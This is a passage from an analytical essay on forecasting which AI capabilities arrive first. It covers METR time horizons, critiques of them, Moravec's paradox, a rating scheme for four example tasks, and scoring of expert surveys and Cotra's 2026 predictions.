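Here *h* is the horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the length of the tasks, not the model's running time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

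The estimates are least certain for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to *How to game the METR plot*, a few extra successes on the longest tasks, whether from luck or from training on similar ones, can raise the horizon considerably. How METR counts cheating can change the estimate even more.

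The estimates of how long people take on each task are uncertain too. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make hard tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data.

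### How much length explains

In early 2025, models completed nearly all of METR's tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took people more than about four hours. METR suggested that agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for each step.

If task length alone determined difficulty, a model might have the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its horizon at 80% success would then be 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of its horizon at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant risk would put the second figure at 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 evidently failed many fairly short tasks and completed some much longer ones, so the tasks must also differ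 in other ways that affect its success.

Clear specifications seem to be one of those differences. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents working from very precise specifications to write a browser or a C compiler, or to port a giant game. These jobs would take people weeks or months, and the agents did better than expected from their measured horizons, though not perfectly. This fits Greenblatt's view that horizons are far longer on software tasks that an agent can test as it works.

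Horizons also differ between domains. When METR compared several benchmarks in July 2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on most programming and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on tests that required them to operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. Poor tools for reading the screen and clicking may have caused part of the gap. The values are long out of date, but they show that horizons for two kinds of computer work can differ by a factor of 30 at the same time.

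OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, in its own research work in the autumn of 2026, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Some of the difference may come from task length, since checking on a run may take less time than writing such code.

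### The November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for publicly available models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

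METR can therefore still track progress on tasks with a clear result, but its measurements on the longest tasks depend on estimates of how long people would take. If people needed half the estimated time for every long task, a horizon in that range would be about half as long as it appears. Timing a skilled person for several weeks on each task would show whether the estimates are right, but it would be very expensive.

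Tasks that require judgment need to be measured differently. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results suggest that judgment delays a milestone, but the evaluation-design result cannot show by how much. A model could improve a great deal and still produce no useful design, because even a model whose designs were useful 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of producing 20 useless ones in a row.

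### Ngo's ranking and Byrnes's objection

In 2023, two years before METR published its first horizons, AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed ranking systems by human working time. He calls a system a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI, for example, would beat experts who have a minute per task. The machine itself has no time limit. If the ranking is right, machines should master tasks that take experts a minute before those that take them a month.

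Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected that an expert's quick answer may depend on years of learning that timing the answer would not measure. The physicist Edward Witten can answer a question about string theory in one second because he has spent decades developing intuitions about it. Byrnes also gave an example from his own work on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser.

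He preferred to ask how many months of training a person would need to do the task if they had read the whole internet but had no special training in the field. Ngo replied that, without any training, people can do many things that the AI systems of the time could not. Ngo also thought his ranking already covered the lidar case, because inventing the sensor takes a month or more and a quiz on one expert's unpublished project is an unfair comparison.

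Byrnes answered that this still puts very different tasks at the same level. He expected language models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, a task that might take a person a month. He did not expect them to do a month of original lidar research without new kinds of algorithm. Ngo agreed that models would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise think. He added that an expert's month-long summary would be much better than a passable one.

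The objection also applies to METR's measurements. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* explains that METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and that someone who already knew the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. The same repair could therefore count as ten hours of work or one. A forecast based on working time has to state what the person knows before starting the task.

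### Checking is not enough

Tasks that are easy to check should tend to come early, since a verifier helps with both training and self-correction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools. However, it had too little early data from WeirdML V2 to rule out a similar change there. AI companies had also deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of that effort. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) also describes the gains from reasoning models as especially large where answers are easy to verify.

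The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows the limits of this explanation. A clock measures each attempt, and by March 2026 volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR then gave six AI models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%.

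METR compared the models with people by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while people needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Two leading contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, which suggests that finding good ideas took more effort than checking them. A task with a fast, objective score can therefore come late in the order if the remaining improvements require new ideas.

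### When instructions leave room for judgment

A programmer told to "fix the crash when the file is empty" has to make choices not covered by the instruction, such as where to put the new code, what to name it and whether to reuse an existing function. Two fixes can pass the same tests even though the software's maintainers would accept only one.

The FrontierCode benchmark scores these choices. The company Cognition built the first edition with more than 20 maintainers of public software projects, who spent about 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the graders use hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled, and claims that the benchmark's grading wrongly accepted solutions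 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis used in its October 2026 index, has 132 private tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. A language model grades each repair against a rubric, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a repair that fails any "blocking" check. Small lapses of judgment can therefore lower a model's score substantially. If a task had eight blocking checks and a model passed each one 95% of the time, it would avoid a zero in only 66% of attempts, assuming the checks were independent.

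FrontierCode deliberately scores requirements that its instructions leave out, a practice OpenAI's auditors counted as a fault in the SWE-bench tests. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement. A programmer can't guess an arbitrary function name, but can see from the existing code that the project uses short functions and a particular style of error message. A rubric that required more than programmers could learn from the code would measure luck or memory instead of judgment.

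Once maintainers have written a rubric for what they want, developers can produce similar rubrics for thousands of other tasks and train models to satisfy them. A milestone that requires judgment is then delayed mainly until someone finds a way to score it. But the language model that applies the rubric can make mistakes, and a rubric for code helps little with choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years which choice was right.

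### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The idea that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and cannot explain how. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it difficult, although the steps may be simple enough to program. This fits the machines of his time but does not explain what happened later. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, lists three things people do effortlessly that AI systems could not do until roughly a decade ago: identify an object in a picture,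 write down speech and resolve simple ambiguities in language. Systems have since matched people on long-standing tests of all three. They reached that level in vision and language within a few years of each other, although vision is far older than language.

A rival account is that machines learn whatever people have recorded in bulk. The internet holds vast amounts of text, images and recordings, but almost no records of the forces in a person's fingers as they fold a shirt. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to read it all. No collection of robot movements contains nearly as many hours, although an hour of video and touch readings contains more information than an hour of reading.

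Physical practice is slow, which makes the shortage harder to fix. A robot that took two minutes to fold a shirt would need 20 years of continuous work to make as many attempts as DeepSeek's model made in training. A thousand robots could do it in about a week, so money can solve this problem, but someone must also supply the shirts, unfold them and repair the robots. Simulation is cheaper, but what a robot learns from simulated cloth may fail on real cloth.

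A robot's hands may also be the problem. Engineers can test this by having a person control the same robot remotely. If the person can fold laundry with it, the hardware is good enough and the problem is the control software. If the person fails too, more training data for that robot won't be enough.

The paradox may also be weaker than it seems, because people remember examples that fit it, such as a machine that excels at chess but trips over a doorstep, and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers. A fair test would compare how hard randomly chosen tasks are for people and for machines. METR's tasks are not a random sample, but within software it found that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. The paradox is more useful for comparing domains, such as proving theorems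 and clearing a table, than for ranking tasks within one.

### Dependence on other people

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no task involves another independent agent, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

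A milestone that involves other people could take longer to reach for two reasons. People make the task less predictable, because a caterer may misunderstand a request or change her mind. They also slow down practice, because a developer can't run millions of attempts with real caterers who take two days to answer.

There is little direct evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The agents are evidently not especially weak at writing to people, though drafting a message is much easier than getting someone to keep a promise. Researchers could isolate the effect of unreliable people by giving agents the same planning task twice, once with simulated suppliers who answer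 accurately and immediately, and once with suppliers who delay, misunderstand and sometimes cancel.

### Required reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. If the logistic curve holds, Opus 4.5's horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% imply horizons of about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. The seven-second figure is far too precise to trust, because a few badly worded tasks could produce it.

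OpenAI's figures suggest that horizons at different levels of reliability can grow at different speeds. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures, placed at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

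| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This result is fragile because each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam also puts the October horizon at 16 minutes for 80% success, using OpenAI's more detailed figures, which he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He finds that this horizon grew much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's benchmark. He estimates about nine minutes for Google.

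He calculates that horizons predicted from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that a computer can grade. Differences in units may also explain part of it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect people who know the code, and those people are ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the gap with OpenAI's figure would shrink to a factor of about three. Either way, a milestone that requires 99% reliability could come years after one that requires 50% reliability on the same work.

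### Four tasks compared

A forecaster can combine the seven causes by rating each task from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 (a severe obstacle). The ratings below are rough judgments about four tasks:

- Write a complete proof for a new problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Port a large program to another programming language, with a full test suite as the only criterion.
- Plan and run a wedding for 100 guests within a budget, by contacting and hiring people.
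- Fold a basket of laundry and put it away in an unfamiliar home.

| Cause | Olympiad problem | Code port | Wedding | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or costly checking | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Length | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Lack of data | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical setting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Need for judgment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Dependence on others | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Required reliability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
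| Total | 3 | 4 | 18 | 13 |

The port's tests run in minutes, but the work could take a person months. The wedding scores 3 for reliability because the couple can't repeat the day. It scores only 1 for physical setting because the people the system hires do the lifting and cooking. The laundry takes about an hour, but the robot must learn where each householder keeps things.

With equal weights, the order is olympiad problem, code port, laundry, wedding. Three of the six pairs keep this order under any nonnegative weights the forecaster chooses. The olympiad problem comes before both the laundry and the wedding, and the port comes before the wedding, because the earlier task in each pair is rated equal or lower on every cause.

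The weights can reverse the other three pairs:

- The port comes before the olympiad problem if checking has more than twice the weight of length.
- The laundry comes before the port only if length has more than 5.5 times the weight of each other cause.
- The wedding comes before the laundry if lack of data and physical setting each have more than about 2.7 times the weight of each other cause.

The olympiad problem and the port are rated so closely that a forecast of which comes first should be little better than a coin flip. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, and accounts of agents porting whole games date from early 2026. That matches the order forecast with equal weights, but anyone who rates these tasks now already knows the result, and a small enough port would have come sooner.

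Adding up ratings also assumes that each cause works separately, which is doubtful for length and checking. Three months of work on a port is less of an obstacle if the agent can test every part as it goes. Multiplying those two ratings would give the port 0 × 3 = 0 and the olympiad problem 1 × 1 = 1. With the other five ratings unchanged, the port's total would be 1 and the olympiad problem's 2, which reverses their order.

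The laundry and the wedding are a better test because the laundry involves the physical obstacles and the wedding involves most of the others. A forecaster who thinks Moravec's paradox will persist should weight physical setting and lack of data heavily and expect the wedding first. One who thinks judgment, other people and the lack of a second chance matter more should expect the laundry first. To settle the disagreement, they would first have to agree on who decides whether the wedding was a success.

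## How well experts forecast the order

Testing how well people predict the order of milestones requires forecasts recorded years in advance. Machine learning researchers made a large set of these in 2016, and enough time has passed to check many of the dates and much of the order.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those invited, 352 researchers, replied. Part of the survey covered the 32 narrow tasks on AI Impacts' list. Some respondents estimated the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

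Many of the thresholds were high. According to AI Impacts, one task required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. Another required a robot to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using hardware not specialised for the job. In mathematics, one task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. A harder one was to routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems worthy of top journals.

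The table converts the median answers that Levermore lists for 11 of the tasks into calendar years.

| Task | 50% chance | 10% to 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2017 to 2021 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft 2* | 2021 | 2018 to 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 2018 to 2026 |
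| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2018 to 2031 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2019 to 2036 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2021 to 2031 |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | 2021 to 2036 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2026 to 2066 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2031 to 2071 |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2066 | 2026 to 2106 |

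Fifteen of the 32 tasks have a median forecast of exactly ten years, so the medians don't rank almost half of the tasks against each other. Such a round number is suspicious for tasks as different as transcribing speech and running a race.

The form of the question also changed the answers. Respondents asked to name a date gave a top-40 song a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked to name a probability gave it 27.5% over the same period.

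One error in the predicted order was clear as soon as the survey answers came in. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2056. That was ten years before the median for proving publishable theorems, which is one of those tasks and so can't come later. Each narrow task was shown to only some of the respondents, so possibly no respondent held both views.

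### The same tasks in later surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that repeated 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey. Each of 296 researchers considered three milestones, so a milestone had about 37 forecasts on average. Respondents forecast when a laboratory would achieve each task and make the result public, whereas respondents in 2016 forecast when it would become feasible. Public achievement can't come before feasibility, so a 2019 forecast with an earlier date than the 2016 one means that opinion had changed.

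Forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks. The date for the Putnam competition moved 29.3 years earlier, the date for the bestseller 24.7 years and the date for publishable theorems 11.9 years. Respondents still expected *Angry Birds* soonest, but its date moved later, from 2020 to 2022. Poker was no longer on the list because the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in July 2019, about two years before the date Zhang and colleagues calculated for the 2016 respondents.

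The Atari forecast shows how wrong experts can be even about the near future. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance that a system would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by 2024. Five to six months after the survey, DeepMind announced Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues count as a pass. Most of the respondents worked in universities and had no way of knowing what DeepMind was about to publish.

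Analysts get different forecast dates for Atari from the 2016 survey. Levermore's median is ten years, or 2026, while Zhang and colleagues give late 2033. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts usually fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve choices, so a published date partly reflects the analysts' method.

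AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and a survey in October 2023 both repeated the original questions almost unchanged. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the later survey, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, yet the forecast dates for the 32 original tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same interval, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

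The forecast date for machines doing every task moved by 13 years while the dates for particular tasks moved by one, and the two shifts are hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2019: forecasts of human-level machine intelligence did not correlate significantly with forecasts of the milestones. Researchers seem to answer the general question from an overall impression of the field rather than by combining their forecasts for individual tasks.

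For some tasks, the forecast date moved later. In 2016, the median respondent gave machine learning systems a 50% chance of producing a song by 2026 that listeners would take for a new one by Taylor Swift. In 2023, respondents expected such a song by 2028.

Researchers answered the most recent survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, had moved earlier again, to 2042. The date by which machines could automate every occupation was 2098, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.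 The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Researchers at the leading AI companies are the most likely to know what will be announced next, but the organisers think the survey underrepresents them because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

### Levermore's score for the dates

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

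Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The survey supplied only three points for each task, so Levermore rounded down. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% at the cut-off of five and a half years. He used 10% as the minimum. Applying his rules to his verdicts gives this calculation:

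| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Six tasks account for 71% of the total error because machine learning systems did them earlier than the experts expected, which was around 2026: making video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining game moves.

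Levermore then tested whether the experts' forecasts were too late or too early overall. Making every forecast 1.5 times later would have worsened the score to 0.27, and making them 1.5 times sooner would have worsened it to 0.29. He estimates that the experts expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and he counted ten. The forecasts therefore had no clear overall bias. Progress was faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

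He concluded that the experts had done fairly well, but a simple comparison makes the result look weaker. Nine of the 32 milestones is 28%, and a forecaster who knew only that total and gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts, who judged each task separately. Reading the experts' probabilities off straight lines between the stated dates also gives 0.22, so rounding does not explain the similarity.

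As evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore compared their score of 0.21 (lower is better) with the 0.31 obtained by randomly reshuffling their forecasts among the tasks. That was a single reshuffle, and it scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible reshuffles. The experts still beat that average, so they matched early dates to the right tasks more often than chance would. However, they were also overconfident, since tasks whose forecasts rounded to 10% came true a quarter of the time, and this cancelled the benefit of matching the dates well.

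### Scoring the order

A separate score for the order uses pairs of tasks in which AI had achieved one task by February 2023 but not the other. The achieved task came first, so a pair counts as correct if the experts gave that task the earlier median date, reversed if they gave it the later one, and tied if the dates were equal. The score excludes pairs in which AI had achieved neither task. It also excludes the 45 pairs in which AI had achieved both, because Levermore's table doesn't include dates of achievement and some of the first achievements are hard to date.

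Pairing each of the 10 achieved tasks with each of the 22 others gives 220 pairs. The experts ordered 105 pairs correctly, reversed 57 and tied 58. Excluding ties, they got 65% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This result, like the one for dates, depends on the verdicts about which milestones have been met. Levermore treats Atari as unmet, but if Agent57 counts as meeting it, the forecasts put 105 pairs in the right order and reversed 66, which is 61% right. His disputed verdicts on explaining moves and sorting could also change the percentage.

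Updating the score to December 2026 requires new verdicts. Three more tasks have fairly clear public evidence:

- In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a simulated American high-school history exam that includes essays.
- In 2024 Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many translation errors as junior professionals, while the survey required only the level of an untrained bilingual person. They tested only a few languages, so this is the weakest of the three.
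- In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The model did not sit the contest under its time limit.

This calculation follows Levermore in counting the other 19 tasks as unmet, although a full audit would probably change the status of some of them. The first four rows compare each achieved task with the 22 that were unmet in February 2023, and the next two compare the newly achieved tasks with the remaining 19.

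| Achieved tasks | Years to 50% | Right | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting; factual questions | 5 | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| The six that arrived early | 10 | 24 | 54 | 54 |
| History essay; translation | 7 | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| Putnam competition | 35 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Pairs among the last three tasks | | 2 | 0 | 1 |
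| Total | | 136 | 85 | 59 |

The score falls to 136 of 221 pairs, or 62%. The largest reversals all involve the Putnam competition. The experts expected it 31 years after *Angry Birds*, 30 years after *StarCraft* and 29.5 years after laundry, but it came before all three. If mathematicians decide that AI systems now routinely prove publishable theorems, that would add 18 reversals and lower the score to 57%. Counting one of the remaining ten-year tasks, such as the 5 km race, as achieved would add three correct pairs and seven reversed ones.

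The experts' forecasts put 62% of the 221 pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But 18 of the 85 reversed pairs result from a single judgement about the Putnam competition, so the 62% is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it would be from 221 independent pairs.

The forecast dates have become less accurate over time than the forecast order. With Levermore's one-year allowance, the relevant forecasts are those for nine and a half years after the survey. If probabilities are again read off straight lines, the experts expected about 17 achievements by then, compared with the 13 counted here. Their Brier score rises from 0.22 to 0.29, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. If telephone banking and recognising an object from one example also count as achieved, the score is 0.26.

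### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts about a benchmark leave less room for argument over verdicts. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. These were the results after the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
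| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to deceive the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH forecast was the furthest off. The best score had been 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic. Google's Minerva reached that level three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also wrongly expected a larger gain on MMLU, the other language benchmark, than on MATH. They were too optimistic about deceptive images, so simply assuming faster AI progress would not have corrected all four forecasts.

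The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests, has also found forecasts that were too low, as the one on MATH was. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. Based on results published after the survey closed, the institute judged that this substantially underestimated progress.

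In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, conducted between April and May 2026, experts predicted that the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These forecasts can be checked at the end of December. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the groups differed much more about the longer term. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

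Forecasters do not always underestimate progress, however. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks in aggregate, but that they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, disagreed in 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought large jumps were likely. They looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ and settled on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

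Other forecasters were no more confident. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the same event a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%.

The systems that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 solved five of the six problems. An observer who had considered Christiano and Yudkowsky equally credible should now consider Yudkowsky about twice as credible as Christiano on this question, because he had given the result about twice the probability, though both had thought it unlikely. Progress toward gold also looks smoother than Yudkowsky's general view would suggest, since DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold a year earlier, although they took far more time than the contest allows.

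The following year's result was less surprising. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had given an 80% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 contest. In July 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

That forecast was one of ten that Cotra published in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five categories she described a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) carried her interim verdicts, which she had reached with help from two AI models:

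| Category | 80% task | Verdict in August | 20% task | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
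| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra thought progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in both games categories, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. By contrast, agents playing *Slay the Spire* won six of ten games at the easiest setting but none of 21 games two levels higher, even with a harness designed for the game.

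The outcome of the prediction about a mathematics paper is ambiguous. AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told the forecaster that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the paper. She thinks the prediction was beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

If the paper counts, AI reached a goal she had given 20% before it had clearly organised a child's birthday party, which she had given 80%. That is the most striking reversal on her list, and the four-minute film gives the only other one. In the other 12 pairs, an 80% task was done and a 20% task was not, so she had 12 of 14 in the right order. If the paper doesn't count, she had 15 of 15. Either result is much better than the 2016 survey's, but she was looking less than a year ahead, and some of her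 pairs were easy, such as predicting that AI would manage a birthday party before a wedding.

She estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her forecasts implied five achievements in the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. Four had occurred by then if the paper is included, but whether it qualifies is ambiguous, and without it progress would be on schedule. The previous year, by contrast, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her prediction.

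Cotra adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems". The same probably applies to most forecasting questions, because people choose tasks with clear results so that the questions can be resolved. A forecaster who does well on such questions may still be far too optimistic about work that is hard to turn into a question.

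### Errors of pace and errors of order

If experts misjudged only the pace of progress, multiplying all their dates by one number would correct the forecasts, and nearly every pair would already be in the right order. Steinhardt's forecasters did underestimate the pace on both MATH and MMLU. The 2016 survey does not fit this pattern, because neither of Levermore's multipliers improved the score for the dates and more than a third of the ordered pairs were reversed.

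Most of those reversals involve the ten tasks, out of 32, that require playing games or controlling robots. Among pairs that include at least one of these tasks, the experts ordered 52 correctly and reversed 50, no better than chance. Among pairs drawn only from the other 22 tasks, they ordered 84 correctly and reversed 35, or 71% correct. They expected about seven of the ten game and robot tasks to be achieved by now, but under the verdicts used here only poker has been, or poker and Atari if Agent57 counts.

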